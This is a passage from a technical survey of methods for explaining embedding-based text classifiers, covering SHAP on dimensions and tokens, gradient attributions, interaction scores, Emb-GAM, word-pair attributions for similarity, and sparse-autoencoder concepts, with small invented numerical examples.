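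The SHAP profiles differed between encoders but did not predict accuracy. The encoders E5-base and GTE-Large reached 89 and 88 percent accuracy, but a few dimensions dominated in E5-base, above all numbers 756 and 114, while GTE-Large's SHAP scores were smaller and spread over many dimensions. Mohammed Ali and Yousif infer that GTE-Large is robust because it doesn't depend on any one dimension, and that E5-base may rely too much on a few. This hypothesis is reasonable, and they could have tested it by deleting the top dimensions and retraining. Dimension 756 was also among the most important for MPNet, but each encoder has its own axes, so the matching number doesn't indicate that the dimension means the same thing in both.

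The study's understandable findings came from sources other than the scores for embedding dimensions. The confusion matrices showed that the classifier mixed up human texts with those of GPT and a few other model families. LIME, applied to words, picked out "algorithm" and "worst-case analysis" in a sample text. Mohammed Ali and Yousif report strong agreement between LIME's words and SHAP's dimensions, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement, and it isn't obvious how to compare a word with a column number.

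Some work that sounds similar scores phrases instead of dimensions. In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) applied SHAP "at the embedding layer" of BERT, but they masked phrases and gave each phrase a score. Their results are therefore not evidence that people can interpret dimension scores.

### How training can favour some axes

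The rotation argument applies when nothing in training distinguishes one set of axes from another. Forbidding negative numbers is one way to distinguish them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, trained image encoders whose last step replaces every negative output with zero. Suppose two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one of them a negative coordinate, which the encoder cannot produce. The only rotations left are those that reorder the axes. Training also pushes the dot product of unrelated images' embeddings towards zero, and without negative numbers to cancel positive ones, the images must use different dimensions. About 90 percent of each image's coordinates were zero.

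To test whether the dimensions had become more meaningful, Wang and colleagues took all images with a nonzero value on a dimension and measured what share belonged to the most common class among them. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports this share for several datasets. On one with ten classes, it was 10 percent for ordinary training and 54 percent for non-negative training. On ImageNet-100, with a hundred classes, it was 1 percent and 15 percent. The figures for ordinary training don't show whether its dimensions are meaningful. Ordinary embeddings have practically no zeros, so every image counts for every dimension, and the share has to equal chance whatever the dimensions mean.

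The 15 percent figure is more informative, because it suggests that non-negative outputs alone don't give each dimension one clear subject. Cui and colleagues attribute this to features that many classes share, such as a blue sky behind both birds and planes. They added a gate that can switch such dimensions off, which raised consistency to 36 percent without making the embeddings worse for classification. Yet a person could easily name a "blue sky" dimension, so the measure gives low scores to some dimensions that a reader would find clear. Both studies used images, and the usual text encoders output negative numbers as well as positive ones.

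Ordinary text encoders can also acquire special axes through the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training. Nearly all these encoders are transformers, which keep one vector per token, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. If an encoder averages the final token vectors, the embedding keeps the stream's coordinates unless a last linear layer mixes them. Layers read and write the stream through matrices that could absorb any rotation, so in theory no coordinate should stand out.

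In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model whose vectors have 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of these sometimes took extreme values in a typical layer. When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the values followed a bell curve, as theory predicts for arbitrary axes. They ruled out the model's normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, which left Adam, a widely used optimiser, as the main suspected cause.

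Adam adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. If the gradient stays at (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves three times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam moves about equally far along both. If the first axis instead pointed along the gradient, Adam would move along the gradient itself. The training path therefore depends on the choice of axes. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same small model twice. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a bell curve, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent and momentum, which treats all directions alike.

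Extreme values show that training treated a coordinate differently, but the coordinate may still have no meaning that anyone could name. Elhage and colleagues leave open what their outliers represent. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the outlier coordinates line up with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few active features, but they give no figures. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with rotations built in. This removed the extreme values from the stream without hurting performance, so the model evidently doesn't need those axes to work.

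### Single neurons and the coordinates of an embedding

The feed-forward block in each transformer layer has much stronger reasons to have meaningful axes. It multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a non-linear function to each one separately. It then multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. Applying the function along rotated axes would generally give a different result, so the neuron axes differ from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) demonstrated the effect by designing activation functions that favour other directions, and the activations clustered around those directions instead.

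For years, most researchers considered single neurons unreadable because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

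In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons of another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers also concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the word "John" in response to two very different prompts, one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time.

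These results don't carry over directly to embedding dimensions. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector is generally nonzero on many coordinates. An encoder of MPNet's size has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so 36,864 neurons write to the same 768 coordinates. Even if every neuron had a single function, each coordinate would combine contributions from thousands of neurons.

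Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers do this in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. The claim rests on argument rather than measurement so far, but if it is right, the same network can have clean neurons and unreadable residual stream coordinates.

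The neuron findings do suggest a better set of things to score. Here are two invented neurons in the last layer of a two-dimensional encoder, with a linear head whose weights are (2, −1):

| Neuron | Activation | Its fixed vector | Added to the embedding | Added to the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.2 |
| Total | | | (2.0, 1.0) | 3.0 |

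Scoring the same output of 3.0 by coordinate splits it into 4 and −1. Rotating the axes would change that split but not the neurons' contributions, because each neuron's vector and the head's weights would rotate together. The calculation is more complicated in a real encoder because attention also adds to the stream, later layers process what earlier neurons added, and most encoders rescale the vectors at the end.

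A list of neurons could also be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss, a measure of prediction error, to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Explaining one classification may take far fewer, since a head uses only part of what the encoder computes. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

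## Explaining a decision by the words of the text

To explain a decision by the words of the text, an analyst treats the encoder and the head as a single function, removes or masks some of the words, and divides the change in output among them. Nobody has to interpret the embedding, because it is only an intermediate result.

Scoring words avoids the problem of arbitrary axes, since rotating the embeddings and adjusting the head to match changes no outputs, even for texts with words missing. The head also doesn't receive embeddings that mix coordinates from different texts, because the encoder computes every embedding from an actual string of tokens. The string may still be odd, and the classifier may react to that. Word scores are also easier to act on, since a customer can delete a word from her review and run the classifier again.

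### SHAP on tokens

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, describe the procedure for transformer classifiers. The tokenizer splits the text into $T$ tokens, and the analyst chooses an output to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. SHAP then draws many subsets of the tokens. For each subset $S$, it keeps the tokens in $S$, replaces the others with a special token for unknown words, and runs the whole classifier on the result. Finally, it finds the token scores whose sums come closest to the recorded outputs $v(S)$, by minimising

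$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{|S|}\,|S|\,(T-|S|)}.$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the output when every token is masked. The weight $k(S)$ is largest for subsets with very few tokens or nearly all of them. In a text of ten tokens, a subset of one token counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces $\phi_0$ and the scores to add up exactly to the output for the full text. Solving with these weights over all $2^T$ subsets gives the Shapley values, and using only a sample of subsets gives an approximation.

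According to Zhao and colleagues, software usually draws $2T + 2048$ subsets for a text of $T$ tokens, so a 200-token review takes 2,448 runs. Each run includes the encoder, whereas scoring embedding dimensions requires running it only once per text. Smaller samples are possible, but *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a Mindful Modeler blog post about applying Shapley values to language models, puts the minimum at a couple of hundred runs.

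The analyst also has to decide how to represent an absent token. Besides masking it, she can delete it or replace it with a randomly drawn token. In an example from Mindful Modeler, other place names replace "Palm Beach". The sentence stays plausible, but the score then measures the effect of "Palm Beach" compared with other places, not with no place.

### What the scores for "not good" hide

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives positive numbers to praise and negative numbers to criticism. The table shows invented outputs from this classifier and a second classifier for the text "not good" and for the same text with words removed.

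| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "not good" | −0.6 | −0.6 |

For classifier A, if "not" joins first, it changes the output by −0.2, and "good" then changes it by −0.4. If "good" joins first, it adds 0.8, and "not" then takes away 1.4. The averages over the two orders are the Shapley values:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12(-0.2 - 1.4) = -0.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.4) = 0.2.$$

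They add up to −0.6, as they should. But classifier B gets the same two scores, and it works quite differently. In B each word has a fixed effect, whatever the other word is. In A, "not" has little effect alone and reverses the effect of "good". The size of this interaction is

$$v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\varnothing) = -0.6 + 0.2 - 0.8 + 0 = -1.2.$$

SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two words, so "not" gets −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 and "good" gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A reader who sees only these scores can't tell how much of each comes from the interaction. She might expect the output to be 0.2 if "not" were deleted, which is true of classifier B, but classifier A's output would be 0.8. She might also conclude that "good" counted in the review's favour, although adding it to "not" makes A's output more negative.

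One remedy is to give pairs of words their own scores. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this for encoders that measure how well a text fits an image. Its method, FIxLIP, masks random parts of the text and the image, and fits a constant, a score for every part and a score for every pair of parts. For classifier A, the fitted scores would be −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −1.2 for the pair, which reproduces all four outputs. In tests on two image collections, explanations with pair scores did better than those without. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to an encoder for medical images and text.

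FIxLIP also has a setting $p$, the probability that each token stays in the input. Baniecki and colleagues introduced it because a text with most of its words masked becomes ambiguous, and a higher $p$ gives more weight to nearly complete texts. Adding $p$ times the pair score to each word's own score gives one score per word. With $p = 0.5$, these are −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good", as before. With $p = 0.9$, they are −1.28 and −0.28, which no longer add up to −0.6. The score of "good" changes sign at $p = 2/3$, so whether "good" counted for or against the review depends on how much weight the analyst gives to texts without "not".

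Pair scores make explanations much longer. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and a typical input to FIxLIP, with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, has 25,425. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the tokens with the highest individual scores, for example the top 72, which still leaves 2,556 pairs. Pair scores also can't fully describe the effect of a phrase such as "not very good" if that effect depends on all three words together.

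### Reaching the words with gradients

Gradient methods don't need to mask anything. They start from the vectors that the encoder's first layer assigns to the tokens. Each of these vectors has hundreds of unnamed coordinates too, so scoring the coordinates would bring back the old problem, but adding up the scores within each token gives one number per word. *Gradient × input*, the simplest of these methods, computes

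$$\alpha_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \sum_j e_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,j}},$$

where $e_t$ is the vector of token $t$. If $e_t$ is (3, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the coordinates score 6 and −1 and the word scores 5. Rotating the axes changes the 6 and the −1, as in the earlier table, but not the 5. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their token scores, uses this method because it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

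The gradient describes the output only very close to the actual input. If the output has levelled off there, a word that mattered a lot can score almost nothing. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along its whole path. Here the path starts from a text in which every token is the unknown token or another neutral one, and the analyst again adds up the scores within each token. The word scores then sum to the difference between the actual output and the output for the starting text. The head has to have gradients, which rules out random forests and XGBoost, whereas SHAP on tokens works with any head.

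Gradient scores also work for search. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each query word contributes to a document's relevance, then averages the scores over the top documents. Words with low or negative scores are candidates for rewording, since they may be pulling in irrelevant documents.

*PLEX* (2025) replaces both masking and gradients with a small trained network. It passes a word's vector and a vector for the whole text through the same layers and uses the cosine similarity of the two outputs as the word's importance. The network is trained to bring these similarities close to given importance scores. It can then explain a new text without altered copies, but its scores are predictions of a word's importance, not measurements of what happens without the word.

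### Features that each belong to one phrase

In the convolutional network of Zhao and colleagues, each internal feature traces back to a phrase. For the sentence "Always do what you are afraid to do", a filter for two-word phrases computes a value for each of the seven pairs of neighbouring words and passes on only the largest, which in this example comes from "are afraid". The network had 50 filters for each phrase length from one to three words, so it turned every review into 150 numbers.

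The method, CNN SHAP, computes a SHAP score for each of these 150 numbers and gives it to the phrase that produced the number. Several filters often pick the same phrase or overlapping ones, so the method merges them and adds up their scores. If "called the customer" has 0.5 and "customer service" has 1.2, the explanation shows "called the customer service" with 1.7. For one negative review of an electronic product, the top phrases included "be unusable", "horrible" and "the bloody thing". Zhao and colleagues also see an advantage in the fact that CNN SHAP can only score phrases that are in the text, whereas SHAP applied to a table of word counts can give a high score to a word that isn't.

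The scores don't show how the prediction would change if someone deleted a phrase. Suppose a filter responds with 5 to "no problems" and with 4 to "works great" in the same review. SHAP compares the 5 with the filter's values on background texts. But if the writer deleted "no problems", the filter would pass on the 4 from "works great", and the prediction might barely change.

This approach fails for averaged transformer embeddings, and not only because each coordinate mixes the whole text. An analyst could get around the mixing if the head is linear, because the output then splits exactly by position:

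$$w\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the final vector at position $t$. But by the last layer, the encoder has adjusted each vector to its neighbours. The vector at "good" in "not good" already reflects the "not", so a score for that position isn't a score for the word. Taking the largest value instead of the average would not solve this either.

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) reports a sign of this in an encoder based on MPNet. The paper explains the similarity of two sentences, one of which contains the word "poorly". In the scores for the vectors of inner layers, "poorly" lowered the similarity, as expected. The scores for the final vectors didn't show this effect, and about 95 percent of them were positive. An exact split of the last layer can therefore be less informative than an approximate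 split of an earlier layer.

### Scoring sentences and chosen groups of words

In a long text, single words are often too small a unit. Zafar and colleagues note that highlighting scattered words removes the context that the classifier used, and that the highlights often include repetitions and synonyms. They compared two ways of scoring sentences, which are to add up the scores of the tokens in each sentence or to have SHAP keep or drop whole sentences. The second way needs far fewer runs of the classifier. A review of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, so exact Shapley values are feasible to compute.

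Zafar and colleagues justify adding up word scores because SHAP scores sum to the prediction. This guarantees the total but not each sentence's share. If words in different sentences interact, adding up a sentence's word scores can give a different result from scoring the sentence as one feature, just as adding up the scores of embedding dimensions can differ from scoring the text as one feature. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores instead of adding them, which can reverse the ranking. A sentence of 20 tokens with a total of 0.8 ranks above a sentence of two tokens with a total of 0.2 when scores are added, but below it when they are averaged (0.04 against 0.1).

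To test how stable the scores are, Zafar and colleagues trained the same model twice from different random starting values. The two versions made the same predictions, so their explanations should match. On film reviews, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more between the two versions than the top quarter of tokens. Repeated runs of SHAP on the same model also gave more consistent results for sentences than for tokens.

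They also compared the trained model with one whose layers above the encoder had random weights. A good method should explain these two models differently, and in almost half of the reviews, the top quarters of the two explanations had no sentence in common. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because short reviews often produce such a mismatch by chance. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54 percent of the time. With hundreds of tokens, a complete mismatch almost never happens by chance.

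An analyst can also choose the groups herself. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this and demonstrates it on a small puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer, and correctly decided against it. With one score per sentence, the sentences about the chef's training and specialities and about the customer's taste in steak scored highest. These were the relevant sentences, but the scores didn't show which facts in them had mattered. The user then scored phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separately. The new scores showed that the model had picked up the decisive facts, namely that the restaurant serves only raw meat and the customer won't eat it.

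A user who can choose groups freely might keep regrouping until the explanation matches what she already believed, so Boyle and colleagues show a fidelity score next to each explanation. To calculate it, the tool removes the highest-scoring groups one at a time and records how quickly the output changes, then does the same while adding groups to an empty text. It plots the change against the percentage of words removed rather than groups, because otherwise a few huge groups would always look good. In the restaurant example, fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the new groups.

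Grouping can also handle "not good". The phrase scores −0.6 as a single feature, which avoids a misleading positive score for "good". But the analyst has to suspect an interaction before grouping the words, and the result no longer shows that "not" reversed the judgement.

### Classifiers that add up phrases

All of these methods approximate a classifier that mixes words in complicated ways. Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, changed the classifier so that an exact split is possible. Their method has four steps. It extracts all words and short phrases from the text, runs each of them through the encoder separately, adds up the resulting embeddings, and trains a linear head on the sum. For two classes, the head's output before the conversion to a probability is

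$$\beta + w\cdot\sum_i h(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w\cdot h(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a phrase, $h(x_i)$ its embedding, and $\beta$ the intercept. Each phrase contributes $w \cdot h(x_i)$, a single number that is the same in every text. Nothing depends on a background or on sampling, and rotating the embeddings changes none of the contributions.

The encoder receives "not good" as a phrase, though it never receives the whole text. The model can therefore represent classifier A exactly, with contributions of −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −1.2 for "not good". In a model trained on film reviews, Singh and Gao looked at the ten two-word phrases that had the strongest interactions in simple word-count models. The phrases' contributions differed clearly from the sums of their single words' contributions. The model learned a strongly negative contribution for "not very" and a strongly positive one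 for "without resorting".

A linear model on phrase counts is as transparent as Emb-GAM but needs a separate weight for every phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases, and in one collection of film reviews, 93 percent of the three-word phrases occurred only once. Emb-GAM needs only one weight per embedding dimension, and it can score phrases that were not in its training data. After training, a developer can store each phrase's contribution in a dictionary and correct any that look wrong.

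The table shows accuracy in percent on five datasets. The encoder was either the original BERT or a version that others had already trained further on each task.

| Dataset | Emb-GAM, task-trained BERT | The same, single words only | Emb-GAM, original BERT | Phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 92.8 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 81.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 86.9 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
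| Emotion in tweets | 89.5 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 89.0 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 72.6 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

With a task-trained encoder, Emb-GAM beats phrase counts by 4 to 8 points on the first three datasets and roughly ties on the tweets. Using only single words instead of phrases lowers its score by 0.4 to 6.4 points. With the original encoder, most of the advantage disappears, and on the emotion data Emb-GAM scores 22 points below phrase counts. This matters because many of the classifiers described here use a frozen encoder with no training on the task.

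These comparisons are with other transparent models, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by replacing a classifier that reads the whole text. Some loss is likely wherever the meaning depends on words that are far apart. For example, in "not one of the many actors in this film is good", no short phrase contains both "not" and "good".

Emb-GAM's contributions account exactly for its own decisions. They don't explain the decisions of a different classifier, so a company that already uses one would have to switch to Emb-GAM to get these explanations.

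### Lists of typical terms

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues explained their review filter with a much simpler method, based on word frequencies. Its steps are as follows:

1. Run the filter on a product's reviews and collect those it classifies as normal.
2. Split these reviews into words, reduce each word to its base form, and remove common words such as "the".
3. Count the remaining words and keep the most frequent ones.
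4. Delete the terms that also appear on the lists of other products, so that only terms specific to this product remain.
5. When the filter accepts a new review, search it for terms on the list and for words with similar meanings, and show the matches as the explanation. The encoder measures similarity in meaning by the cosine between word embeddings.
6. When the filter flags a review, explain the decision by the absence of such terms.

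The method makes no altered copies of the review, so it needs far less computation than SHAP. The result is also easy to understand. For example, a review is classified as a review of chocolate bars because it mentions things people mention when they review chocolate bars.

The list depends on the classifier only through the labels in the first step, so any classifier that accepted the same reviews would get the same list, even if it worked completely differently. The method also cannot explain some decisions. If the filter flags a review of a gaming mouse whose writer complains that she had ordered chocolate bars, the method cannot show why, because the expected terms are present. Nor can it show why the filter accepts a review that contains none of the terms or anything close to them.

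### Word pairs behind a similarity score

Some systems compare a text's embedding with that of another text, such as a labelled example, a class description or a search query. The output is then a similarity between the two texts. A word in one text matters only in relation to words in the other, so it makes sense to score pairs of words, one from each text.

This is easy for an encoder that does nothing but average its token vectors. If one text has token vectors $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and the other $b_1,\dots,b_m$, the dot product of the embeddings is

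$$\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i a_i\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_j b_j\Bigr) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} a_i\cdot b_j,$$

so each pair of tokens contributes its own dot product, divided by $nm$. A real encoder has many non-linear layers. Möller and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to this case in 2023. They move each text along a straight line from a reference made of padding tokens, which carry no content, and average how strongly the embedding responds to each token vector along the way. Call this average response $J_{a,i}$ for token $i$ of the first text, and $r_i$ the reference vector. The pair's contribution is

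$$A_{ij} = \bigl(J_{a,i}(a_i - r_i)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(J_{b,j}(b_j - r'_j)\bigr),$$

with the same notation for the second text. If the reference has an embedding of zero, the contributions add up exactly to the similarity score. In one of their examples, the contributions connected "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

Getting a reference with an embedding of zero meant shifting all embeddings and retraining the encoder. In the best case, this lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. A year later, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, reduced this drop to 0.003 and proposed an approximation for encoders that have not been retrained. The approximation's contributions add up to roughly the similarity plus one, because the two references are almost identical, and there is no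 way to know how this extra amount is spread over the pairs.

The approximation is reliable only in some cases. For sentence pairs with a similarity above 0.5, its ranking of the token pairs had a correlation of 0.60 with the exact ranking at the tenth of the encoder's twelve layers, but only 0.40 at the ninth. The two methods agreed better on the highest contributions than on the full rankings. For very dissimilar sentences, they did not agree.

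Even exact contributions usually belong to token vectors from deep inside the encoder, so a contribution for "good" and "bad" comes from the vectors at those positions, which already contain some of their context. Earlier layers are harder to use because they need many more steps. In the MPNet-based encoder, 50 steps along the line were enough for a small error at the ninth layer, but for layers below the seventh the error had not settled after 2,500. The matrix is also hard to summarise. The top 5 percent of pairs added up to 77 percent of the score on average, but this varied so much between sentences that Möller and colleagues needed at least 78 percent of the pairs for a reliable account.

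Using word pairs, Möller and colleagues (2024) confirmed that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.96. After the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity was 0.98. If a classifier uses such embeddings, a low score for "not" may accurately explain a poor decision.

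*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) released XPLAINSIM, a toolkit that computes word-pair contributions for many published encoders. Few values tend to stand out in the raw matrices, so the toolkit can reduce them to a short list of matching words. For an English and a German sentence about a dog chasing a kitten, it matched "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze". Across ten languages, the lists from the best encoders reached an F1 score of about 0.64 against alignments made by people, compared with 0.25 for matching words by position.

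They also examined a search model and found that 97.6 percent of the contributions of stop words, such as "the" and "of", lay within 0.05 of zero. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words. But the standard list they used also contains "no" and "not", so ignoring stop words could make the model miss negation. The method requires too much computation for long texts.

A word's contribution to a similarity score also differs from the effect of deleting the word. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) describes a search method that adds matches between single tokens to the similarity of whole embeddings. In one example, removing the contributions of six query words moved the relevant text from rank 1 to rank 32, while removing the contribution of "progress" alone left it at rank 1. These removals changed only the scores, not the embeddings. Deleting the six words from the query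 would make the encoder compute new vectors for the remaining words, and the text could rank differently.

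## Explaining a decision by concepts found in the embedding

Word scores show where the evidence is in a text, but the reader still has to work out what the words have in common. If "snack", "tasting" and "sweet" all count towards accepting a review, the classifier may be responding to mentions of food or to praise of any kind. A score for the concept "mentions food" would distinguish between the two.

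Most objections to scoring embedding dimensions are about the dimensions, not the attribution formula. The same formula gave useful scores for the pump because an engineer knows what vibration is. Concept-based methods therefore keep attribution but apply it to features that people can understand. They find directions in the embedding space that correspond to properties of texts, name them, and score how much each one contributed to the decision.

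The two-step method of Chormai and colleagues can also combine concept scores with word scores by dividing each concept's share of the output among the words. For example, if "mentions food" contributes 3.0, 1.8 of it might come from "snack" and 1.2 from "tasting". Under some assumptions about the model, a word's contributions to all the concepts add up to its ordinary attribution score.

### Concept vectors, completeness and factorisation

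The first methods started from concepts that the analyst had already named. In TCAV, which Kim and others introduced in 2018, the analyst collects examples that have a property and examples that lack it, and fits a linear classifier that separates their embeddings. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector $v$, which points towards the property. The sensitivity of the head $g$ to the concept is the slope of its output in that direction, $\nabla g(e)\cdot v$, where $e$ is the embedding. For a linear head with weights $w$, the sensitivity is $w\cdot v$ for every text, whether or not it has the property, so to explain a single decision the analyst also has to measure how much of the concept the text contains.

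*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes later methods that need no list of concepts chosen in advance. One of them, ACE, finds candidate concepts automatically. Another looks for a complete set of concepts, meaning that the amount of each concept in a text is enough for the classifier to make its decisions. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, or 80 percent using only the concepts, and guessing is right 50 percent of the time, the set's completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

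*The Language of Trauma* (Schirmer, Leemann et al., 2024) used completeness-based concepts alongside SHAP to explain a classifier that recognises descriptions of traumatic events in texts ranging from genocide tribunal transcripts to online counselling. SHAP scored single tokens, while the concepts grouped related passages. Together with another token-scoring method, the concepts pointed to sexual abuse and experiences of death as themes in all the datasets. The paper also cautions that meaningful concepts are hard to find without labelled examples.

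Matrix factorisation finds many directions at once. It stacks the embeddings of many texts into a matrix $E$ and approximates it by a product,

$$E \approx CD,$$

where each row of $D$ is a direction and each row of $C$ lists how much of every direction one text contains. Non-negative factorisation forbids negative numbers, so that a text is a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other. Chormai and colleagues cite a comparison in which it represented a network more faithfully than clustering did. They also warn that directions chosen to fit the embeddings may be ones that the classifier ignores. This applies to sparse autoencoders as well, which learn to reproduce embeddings and usually know nothing about the head.

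### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that performs a factorisation of this kind, usually with many more features than the embedding has dimensions. Its first layer computes the features' activations,

$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,e + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in a common version, keeps only a fixed number of the largest ones. The second layer multiplies each activation $c_k$ by the feature's direction $d_k$ and adds the results to a constant vector $b$, giving the reconstruction $\hat e = b + \sum_k c_k d_k$. Training makes the squared distance between $e$ and $\hat e$ small. Versions without a fixed number of active features add a penalty on the activations.

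The large number of features reflects an assumption that embeddings encode far more properties of text than their few thousand dimensions, although each text has only a few of these properties. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. Its embedding should show that the text is about tennis, names two particular players, and describes a decisive victory in England.

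Sparsity helps distinguish features when there are more of them than dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third. An autoencoder that allows only one active feature has to use the third.

Researchers usually have a language model name the features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show the model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common. To test a name, researchers give a language model only the name and some new texts, and ask it to predict how active the feature is in each text. The name's score reflects how closely these predictions match the actual activations.

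### Adding up a decision

The reconstruction is never perfect. If $r$ is the residual, the part of the embedding that the autoencoder misses, then

$$e = b + \sum_k c_k d_k + r,$$

and a linear head with weights $w$ computes

$$w\cdot e = w\cdot b + \sum_k c_k\,(w\cdot d_k) + w\cdot r.$$

The number $w\cdot d_k$ is the concept's weight, which is the same for every text. Its activation $c_k$ differs from text to text, and the product of the two is its contribution. Here is an invented example, in which the filter for chocolate-bar reviews reads about a tasty snack in a torn packet:

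| Part | Activation | Concept weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | | +0.1 |
| "mentions food" | 2 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| "mentions damage" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual | | | +0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the head has an intercept, it belongs in the base. Rotating the axes would leave every number in the table unchanged, as it would the contributions of single neurons.

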